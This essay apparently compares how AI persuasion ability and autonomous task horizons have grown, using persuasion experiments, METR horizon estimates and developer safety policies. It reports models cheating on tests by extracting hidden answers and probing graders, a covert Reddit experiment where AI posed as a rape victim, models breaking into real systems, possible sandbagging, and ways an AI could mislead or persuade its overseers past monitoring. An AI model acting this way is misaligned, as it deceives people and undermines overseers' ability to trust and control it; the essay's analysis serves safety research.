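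The UK AI Security Institute also looked for real-world effects. In its survey of nearly 2,500 British voters, 32% of chatbot users had used AI to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters. In an experiment, researching political issues with a chatbot improved people's knowledge about as much as searching the internet. This is reassuring about chatbots that answer questions, but it doesn't measure the effect of models used to persuade people.

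### What a persuasion series would need

No group appears to have repeated the same persuasion test over several years. OpenAI's forum test would be easy to repeat, but it measures how persuasive a reply seems to raters, and its percentile scale stops at 100. The UK AI Security Institute plans regular editions of the Trends Report and has helped run very large persuasion experiments, so it would be well placed to start this kind of repeated testing.

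Public opinion changes, so repeating the same questions would not be enough. A policy that had moderate support in 2025 might be popular by 2028, which would leave less room for persuasion. Each round would need a new control group, participants recruited in the same way, and some issues carried over from the previous round. New issues could replace those on which opinion had moved too far.

Each round should also include an old model whose weights are public, since a company can change or withdraw a commercial model. Suppose the old model has an effect of 9 points in 2026 and the best new model has 13. In 2028, the old model has 7 and the best new model again has 13. The best effect appears unchanged, but the lead over the old model has grown from 4 points to 6. The old model's weaker result shows that people had become harder to persuade, or that the issues had become harder to change minds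 on. METR used a similar safeguard when it enlarged its task suite, re-estimating horizons for earlier models such as GPT-4. METR (2026) attributed the changes in those horizons mainly to the new tasks and random noise.

Detecting small improvements would take large samples. If individual results vary with a standard deviation of 15 points, an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point change in the lead would require about 7,000 conversations with each model in each round, or about 28,000 for two models and two rounds. That is expensive, but the *Science* experiments had almost 77,000 participants. Including human persuaders would cost more, and they would have to be similarly skilled and paid in each round.

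Finally, the series would need harder tests to avoid the ceiling. Researchers could give participants money, ask them to donate £1, £10 or £100 of it, and find the amount that a model persuades half of them to give. This persuasion horizon, measured in pounds, could keep doubling for much longer than an attitude score. It would still have to pass the checks that Nguyen and Fithian applied to hours. The amount would have to predict how often people refuse, and a tenfold increase would have to be about equally difficult anywhere on the scale. Even then, there would be no obvious way to convert pounds of persuasion into hours of software work.

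## How fully each capability is drawn out in testing

The two trends can be compared fairly only if tests of both capabilities come about equally close to what models can do, and they probably don't. Elicitation is the prompting, tools, training and effort that testers use to bring out a model's best performance. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's test performance and the best it could do. Nobody can observe this gap directly, because the best possible performance is unknown. Researchers can only put more effort into elicitation and see whether the score rises.

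If tests always understated a model's time horizon by the same proportion, the doubling time would be unchanged, as it would be with a constant error in the human times. For example, if tests always measured two thirds of the true horizon, the missing third would equal about two months of progress at one doubling every 3.6 months. The same kind of error matters more for persuasion, where the measured effect has grown slowly. Understating that effect by 3 points would be an error about as large as the difference between the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o.

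### Effort in horizon tests

Much of the elicitation happens before METR tests a model, because developers already train heavily on programming. Epoch AI found faster progress in programming and mathematics, but no comparable acceleration on WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models have no external tools. This may be because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on this set-up, Epoch AI suggests. The benchmark has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so Epoch AI could have missed an acceleration.

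METR then tunes the agent on a small set of practice tasks. Its staff choose a scaffold that suits the model and fix failures caused by the set-up. After that, they run each main task six times, for about 1,000 runs in total. Keeping the practice tasks separate prevents the tuning from inflating the score. Afterwards, staff check whether the agent had a large enough budget of tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

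The six runs make the estimate more precise but do not raise it, because failed runs count too. A user who needs only one success, and can recognise it, can complete more tasks with the same model. In Cotra's count of long software tasks, Opus 4.6 solved far more of them at least once than it solved reliably.

Developers sometimes help testers draw out a model's capabilities. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up its coding agent, access to the model's unedited reasoning, and a "railfree" version, presumably one with fewer safeguards (METR, 2026).

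Time is a tighter limit on how fully evaluators can draw out a model's capabilities. A horizon evaluation typically takes METR at least one to two weeks. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 before its release and used five tasks in an evaluation it called preliminary. A company can spend months learning how to get the best from its own model, and customers keep finding better methods after release. Early measurements are therefore likely to understate capability somewhat.

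### Effort in persuasion tests

In their experiments against expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues gave public models written instructions but did not train them. The fact-based strategy they used to change attitudes had been the best one in tests on models from early 2025 or before. Reusing it on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 is a bit like testing a new agent with last year's scaffold, because a newer model might do better with a strategy that older models carried out badly, such as working out what lies behind a person's objection.

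Limits on deception also restrict what these tests can show. Developers train public models to avoid deceiving people, and researchers can't ethically let a model tell volunteers just anything. It is unclear how much these limits reduce measured persuasion. Anthropic's most persuasive instructions in 2024 allowed the model to invent facts, but telling a Llama model to make things up did not make it more persuasive in the *Science* experiments. Neither study tested a model that kept up a false identity for weeks.

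Most experiments also give the persuader a single conversation, so if its last argument fails, it can't come back the next day with a better one. A coding agent, by contrast, can run its program, see the error and try again.

A shortage of training data is another obstacle. Training a model to persuade from conversations requires a record of what each person believed before and after, which ordinary chat logs seldom contain. The experiments do record this, but a UK AI Security Institute policy prevents Hackenburg and colleagues from sharing most of their transcripts, and they published 24 examples. Many transcripts contain personal data, and those annotated with persuasion outcomes could help someone train a persuasive model. The policy is a sensible precaution, but it makes it harder for outsiders to find out how much such training would add. Developers face no equivalent shortage of training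 data for software tasks.

### The forum results

The best-known evidence for an elicitation gap in persuasion comes from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. GPT-4o placed in the 78th percentile in OpenAI's test, while the covert University of Zurich experiment reported a result in the 98th. Linch takes this difference as a sign that ordinary tests draw out too little of a model's persuasive ability.

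The Zurich team's accounts replied to 1,061 posts between November 2024 and March 2025. On this forum, people award a "delta" to a reply that changed their view. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's extended abstract, gives results for the 478 posts that nobody later deleted. The percentiles compare each type of AI reply with forum users who had written at least 30 comments in the previous year. "Experts" had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year.

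| Type of reply | Share that earned a delta (95% confidence interval) | Percentile among all users | Percentile among experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that saw only the post | 17% (12% to 23%) | 98th | 96th |
| AI that also had personal details | 18% (13% to 25%) | 99th | 98th |
| AI fine-tuned on successful replies | 9% (5% to 14%) | 88th | 75th |
| Human baseline | 3% (2% to 3%) | – | – |

The team put more effort into each reply than most laboratory studies do. The model wrote 16 drafts of each reply, and an AI judge chose between them in a knockout tournament. A perfect judge would on average have picked a draft better than about 94% of the model's drafts. The real gain was probably much smaller, since AI judges can be poor at predicting what persuades people, as Anthropic found.

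### The ethical breach

The people who received these replies had not agreed to be in an experiment and did not know they were dealing with an AI. For the personalised replies, another model guessed each poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from up to 100 earlier posts and comments. The AI also posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Anyone who reconsidered a view because of the supposed rape victim's account would have been relying on false evidence.

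The university's ethics committee had approved the study, and a researcher reviewed every reply for harmful or unethical content, but neither safeguard stopped the false identities. The Decoder reports that these became public when the forum's moderators published an analysis of the comments. The moderators complained to the university, and Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* reports that Reddit threatened to sue. The team decided not to publish its results, so the abstract is the main record of the experiment.

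### Why 78 and 98 are not a clean comparison

The two most successful types of Zurich reply came from a combination of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, although Linch attributes the replies to GPT-4o. Only the fine-tuned replies, which ranked at the 88th percentile, came from GPT-4o alone. The closest single-model comparison is therefore 78 against 88, and it is still imperfect because the 88 is for a fine-tuned version.

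The percentiles also measure different things. OpenAI compared single replies, while the Zurich team compared the AI's average success rate with the averages of individual users. A user's good and bad replies partly cancel out, so averages vary less than single replies, and the same lead gives a higher percentile.

Suppose, for illustration, that the quality of replies follows a bell curve with the same spread for AI and people. A 78% chance of beating a random human reply then means that the average AI reply is 1.09 standard deviations better than the average human one. If users' averages vary half as much as single replies (an invented figure), the AI is 2.18 of those smaller standard deviations above the average user. The same replies would then place it between the 98th and 99th percentiles of users.

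The two tests differed in the posts they covered, as well as in whether they measured ratings or real changes of mind. The Zurich software skipped posts that required knowledge of events after 2023, where the models would have been weakest. More than half of the posts were also excluded because someone deleted them. If none of the deleted posts had earned a delta, the AI's overall success rate would fall from about 15% to 7%, still more than twice the human baseline.

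The AI's success on the forum is therefore fairly convincing, but the 20-point difference between the percentiles is weak evidence of an elicitation gap. The experiment also had no group that received a single honest draft from one model, so we can't tell how much the extra drafts, the mix of models or the lies contributed.

### When a success is not legitimate

Some errors make models look more capable than they are. An agent can pass a software task by cheating, which METR defines as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task disallows. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others, it hid exploits in intermediate submissions to learn about the tests it would face.

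METR normally counts such runs as failures. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depends almost entirely on that choice.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | – |

METR (2026) published these estimates in June. The trade publication R&D World reports that METR considers none of them a robust measurement. The estimates range from 11.3 to 270 hours, a difference of 4.6 doublings, or more than 16 months of progress at the pace reported in November.

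The usual rule can also make a model look too weak, since an agent that cheated might have solved the task honestly if there had been no loophole. Leaving those runs out avoids this problem but removes the data on several long tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide. METR also thinks the wording of its instructions can affect how often models cheat, so two models' horizons could differ partly because the models respond differently to that wording.

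Cheating that nobody flags for review has the opposite effect, because it still counts as a success. A cheating run is weak evidence of whether a model can do the assigned work, but the ability to find flaws in a test environment is itself worrying.

### Paid listeners and restricted opponents

Persuasion tests also use conditions that inflate their results. Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants about £12 an hour and excluded anyone who failed an engagement check scored by GPT-4. The 14-point effect is therefore an average for attentive participants, and it overstates the effect on people who have no reason to listen.

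The bans on pasting text and on typing while waiting for a reply also held back the human persuaders more than the AI. Coached debaters averaged 4.7 turns per conversation, compared with 6.5 for the unrestricted AI. If prepared answers had let the debaters make twice as many factual claims, the AI's lead over them would have fallen from 4.1 points to 1.5, based on the earlier estimate of 2.6 points per doubling. This calculation assumes that claims cause the persuasion, and it ignores the possibility that pasted answers would sound stilted. The restrictions affect only how the AI ranks against people, because its own effect was measured against the control group.

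### The likely net error

METR's horizons for software tasks have errors in both directions. Short testing periods, the strict rule on cheating, and the omission of failed human attempts, which ErnestScribbler examined, make the horizons too low. Unnoticed cheating and contractors who are new to each task make them too high, and most of METR's alternative analyses lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6. The net error could plausibly be a factor of two either way, which is less than four months of progress at the current pace.

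The companies' own records suggest that METR's time horizon overstates AI systems' general ability to work unsupervised. The horizon's growth probably also overstates how fast that ability is improving, because developers have aimed more and more training at the kind of task METR measures.

Persuasion with a willing listener is more likely to be underestimated. In the *Science* experiments, better post-training or selection of replies added between 0.6 and 3.5 points, depending on the model and method. Similar gains would raise the AI's average effect from about 13 points to between 14 and 17. Repeated contact or sustained deception could add more, but nobody has measured either well enough to estimate how much. The true trend is also probably somewhat steeper than the measured one, because models changed while the instructions stayed the same. The case for a steeper trend is weaker than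 the case for a higher level, since nobody has shown that newer models respond better to a different strategy.

More elicitation would do little to increase the number of people who talk to a model, so the model can be more persuasive than tests show and still have less influence than its scores seem to imply. Models may also deliberately underperform when they recognise a test, which would make tests understate either capability even more.

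### Experiments that would measure the gap

For persuasion, researchers could randomly assign people to versions of the same model with different amounts of elicitation: one with the usual instructions, one with new instructions chosen for that model, and one trained on real changes of opinion. If individual results have a standard deviation of 15 points, about 390 conversations per version would give an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference. The conversations are affordable, but the third version would be dangerous, so the work would suit a government institute that could keep the model to itself.

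Researchers could measure the errors in the other direction with two small changes to existing experiments. They could pay all participants for the attitude surveys but make the conversation optional and unpaid for half the participants, then compare the average attitude shift among everyone assigned to each group, including those who leave at once. They could also let a random half of the human persuaders paste in their own notes, and check that no AI had written them.

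The forum comparison requires measuring the same replies by both contractors' ratings and forum members' real changes of mind. Forum members could agree in advance to receive some AI replies without knowing which ones, and contractors could then rate those replies alongside human ones. The AI would have to be honest about who it was, or at least not invent a life story. This would show how far the ratings predict changes of mind, without the Zurich team's deception.

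For autonomy, METR could run the same tasks with one, four and sixteen times the usual token budget. If success were still rising at the largest budget, the usual score would be too low. METR could also close the loopholes that GPT-5.6 Sol used and rerun those tasks to see whether the model could solve them legitimately. To estimate how much cheating goes unnoticed, reviewers could examine a random sample of unflagged successes. If they checked 60 and found no cheating, the true rate among unflagged successes would probably be below 5%.

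## Which threshold is crossed first

Which capability comes first depends on the threshold. AI was beating expert persuaders in conversation by late 2025, a few months before METR measured a time horizon longer than a working day. But OpenAI slowed its training in August 2026 because of hacking, which a model can do without persuading anyone.

### Seven candidate thresholds

The table dates each threshold by the earliest good evidence. The working-day threshold is a task length of eight hours and the working-week threshold is 40 hours, both at a 50% success rate.

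| Threshold | Date | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Matching laypeople in text | 2024–2025 | Claude 3 Opus about level with crowd workers; Claude 3.5 Sonnet ahead of crowd workers paid to persuade |
| Beating experts in text | Late 2025 | AI ahead of elite debaters by 4.6 points (Hackenburg and colleagues) |
| Lasting change in a population | Not shown | 1.9 points left among participants after about ten months; no sign of AI persuasion in the 2026 midterms (Tadepalli) |
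| Day-long time horizon | February 2026 | About 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 |
| Week-long time horizon | By November 2026 | About a work week for GPT-6 Astra |
| Meeting an employer's standard unaided | Not met by November 2026 | None of six models good enough for Epoch AI's office work |
| Running an influence campaign alone | Not shown | High scores for Claude Mythos 5.1 in a simulation, with AI models as the targets |

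These dates show when someone ran the right test, which may be long after a model could have passed it. METR measured GPT-5 and Opus 4.6 in the months they came out. Persuasion experiments take longer, and Linch notes that those published before June 2026 covered only models from 2024 and 2025. In the *Science* experiments, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved attitudes by 11.8 points, more than the 8.3 points elite debaters later achieved on other issues. If that model could already have beaten the debaters, AI passed the expert threshold almost a year before the day-long horizon.

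The autonomy dates depend on how reliable the agent has to be. At the stricter standard of 80% success, the latest models' horizon is probably about 7 hours, so they still had not quite reached a day-long horizon in November.

### What developers and regulators count

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI now tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement met these criteria. Long-range autonomy went on a second list, for capabilities that might cause severe harm but do not yet meet the criteria. Persuasion is on neither list. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model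 behaviour, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

OpenAI did not say which criterion persuasion failed. The last criterion is the most likely, since opinions usually change gradually and can change back. Later experiments have weakened the argument that persuasion can't be measured, although a conversation's effect is much easier to measure than severe harm.

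Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI had not kept persuasion even as a research category, and considered its earlier inclusion a strength that other companies' policies lacked. In Fortune (2025), Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe suggested that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as an issue for society and regulators. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised OpenAI for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models. This change also matters for persuasion, because differences in post-training have affected persuasiveness more than differences in model size.

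Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is rewriting the framework. The plans OpenAI announced in August cover monitoring, alignment and security but do not mention persuasion.

Google has kept the manipulation threshold that Google DeepMind (2025) introduced in September 2025. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches this threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and severe harm could reasonably follow. Google calls this level exploratory. It recommends weaker protection against theft for such a model than for one that speeds up AI research, because manipulation would do harm more slowly and society can defend itself. It recommends the strongest protection for a model that could replace any of Google's teams of AI researchers at a similar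 cost.

Google DeepMind (2026) described how it tests for manipulation. Researchers measure participants' attitudes, then randomly assign them to no AI, a model explicitly told to steer them, or a model not explicitly told to do so. Afterwards they measure attitudes again and observe behaviour. They record how well a model manipulates and how often it tries. Such tests can show that a model changes beliefs, but Google would still have to judge whether this could lead to severe harm.

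Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research. None is specifically about persuasion. Anthropic's system cards include tiers for influence campaigns, but these are separate from the policy.

Anthropic may be close to its research threshold. The threshold is crossed if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. METR's October estimate of 1.9 times the historical rate is close to a doubling, but it covers only clearly defined tasks, while the policy refers to overall capabilities. The policy also sets a stricter baseline, the fastest sustained progress without much help from AI.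 In February, Anthropic (2026) had already written that it was becoming difficult to rule out an earlier version of the research threshold.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, treats persuasion as a more central risk. The code is voluntary, and developers can use it to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Signatories with the most advanced models must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation includes distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. The code sets no numerical threshold, so companies define their own. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it, so they have to assess manipulation even though their main safety policies have no level for it.

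### The case for persuasion first

If a threshold means outperforming skilled people, AI seems to have crossed the one for persuasion first, and the prediction Altman made in 2023 looks right so far. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a new persuader drawn from any of the groups in their first two experiments had less than a 0.1% chance of being more persuasive than the AI. A year after those experiments began, no model could do Epoch AI's office work to the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

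However, the persuasion task took fourteen minutes, and much of Epoch AI's work takes far longer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a one-hour horizon, so it could already complete most fourteen-minute software tasks. That doesn't show that it outperformed expert programmers, but persuasion may have crossed its threshold first largely because the chosen task was short. Winning a sceptical stranger's trust over two months would be a fairer comparison with a long software project.

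The threshold of beating debaters also measures only skill, which may do little harm by itself when so few people reply to a campaign's texts. This argument therefore supports Altman's prediction more than the fear behind it.

### The case for autonomy first

If a threshold means the ability to do serious damage, AI is more likely to cross it first through autonomy than through persuasion. Measured task horizons have been growing about tenfold a year, while persuasive effects have shown no clear growth since late 2025.

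The strongest evidence comes from security incidents in 2026. Axios reports that an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then found evidence that its models had broken into real systems during evaluations. In September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, the higher of the framework's two levels. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

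Hacking suits agents unusually well because it gives quick feedback. OpenAI's agents still fail most of the longer research tasks they are given, and no one has shown that a model can hide a plan from its overseers for months. The evidence is therefore much stronger for autonomous hacking than for autonomy in general.

The argument also assumes that an AI needs autonomy to have real influence. That is true of an AI that campaigns for its own ends, but not of a popular assistant or of chatbots that a human strategist directs.

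### The case for both together

The third argument is that each capability is most dangerous when combined with the other. An AI running its own persuasion campaign has to keep track of what it is doing, and an agent pursuing a hidden aim may have to explain away whatever its overseers notice. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI already combines abilities in this way. It covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that are moderately capable of both autonomous action and subterfuge.

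The two capabilities could also share an obstacle. Tadepalli describes real-world persuasion as a "fuzzy" (hard to evaluate) task and suggests that it may show whether AI progress will extend to other fuzzy tasks, such as research. If poor judgement limits models at both, one advance in training could improve both. But the main obstacle to campaign chatbots is that people don't reply, and better research judgement would not necessarily change that.

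The best objection is that many harms need only one of the two abilities. Astra can attack a server without being persuasive, and a fraudster's chatbot can persuade someone to hand over their savings without being able to plan. People can also supply whichever ability the AI lacks. The argument is most convincing for an AI acting alone against its developers' wishes. It is weak for misuse by people, which will probably come earlier.

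### What each order means for early warning

If persuasion crosses its threshold first, the experiments against experts will have been an early warning, but neither OpenAI's framework nor Anthropic's policy has a persuasion level that such results could trigger. More debates against champions would add little. It would be more useful to watch for a model that changes high-stakes decisions, gains influence through repeated contact, or persuades staff to give it access.

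If autonomy comes first, warnings will come from capability tests and security logs, and some already have. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face breach and the early evidence about Astra. The company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and put its largest planned run on hold. It also began monitoring Astra whenever the model used tools, which takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

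This warning worked only in part, because a model other than Astra had already broken into Hugging Face's systems without being designated Critical. OpenAI had not placed any model at that level before. Thresholds based on capability tests need to leave a wide margin, and developers also have to secure the tests.

If the two capabilities develop together, separate scores could be falsely reassuring. A model that plans well but persuades poorly might become dangerous after a modest improvement in persuasion, even though that improvement would look unimportant on its own. Developers would need to test the combination, for instance by giving an agent a hidden aim and checking whether it can keep a human reviewer's approval for several weeks.

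### Persuading the overseers

Low response rates and fading effects limit AI persuasion in elections, but they would do little to protect the people who oversee an AI. Reviewers have to read what the model produces, and the persuasion only has to last until they approve a release or grant access. The fourteen-minute experiments may therefore be better evidence about safety reviews than about elections.

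Reviewers have some advantages over the volunteers in those experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points compared with 7.0). In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, warning people about a chatbot's aim halved its effect. Expertise and warnings probably help, but neither removed the effect. None of the participants were auditors examining a model they suspected.

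A model could also mislead its overseers without arguing with them, since even a reviewer who reasons well might be working from a false report. Anthropic's policy anticipates that AI systems may do much of the research behind risk assessments while being good at deception. In that case, it recommends that analysts consider whether an AI has manipulated much of the key evidence.

OpenAI's monitoring rules offer some protection. When the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A persuasive explanation from the model should not meet that standard, but tired staff under pressure to keep an expensive run going might accept one. It would be harder for the model to persuade its way past the rule if separate reviewers worked from raw logs instead of the model's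 summaries.

### How short the interval could be

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, expects AI to cross the remaining autonomy thresholds soon. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers choose to slow down substantially. At roughly that point, a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

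They used several methods to date the superhuman AI researcher.

| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| Their full model, adjusted to match AI's estimated effect on progress in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the trend in how much AI speeds up software research | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's record of automated tasks | Late 2027 |
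| Extending staff reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |

These dates fall about 15 to 31 months after November 2025, when the typical conversation in the first expert persuasion experiments took place. AI that surpasses experts at nearly everything could follow the superhuman researcher within months. Such AI would almost by definition meet an employer's standard and be able to plan a campaign. It might not cause lasting change in a population, because people could still ignore it.

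The forecasts rest heavily on METR's assessment of Anthropic, which Lifland and colleagues call their biggest source of evidence. They infer from it that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. They could not firmly explain the miss and warn that their quickly written analysis may contain errors. Outsiders also can't check the main input because of Anthropic's redactions. The exact months therefore deserve little confidence, but an interval of a year or two is plausible enough to plan for.

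Some existing safeguards would be slow by comparison. Google commits to reviewing its framework at least once a year, and Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months. The follow-up that measured how much of AI's persuasive effect lasts reached people a median of ten months after their conversations. A similar study starting in December 2026 would produce results around October 2027, after several of the dates in the table.
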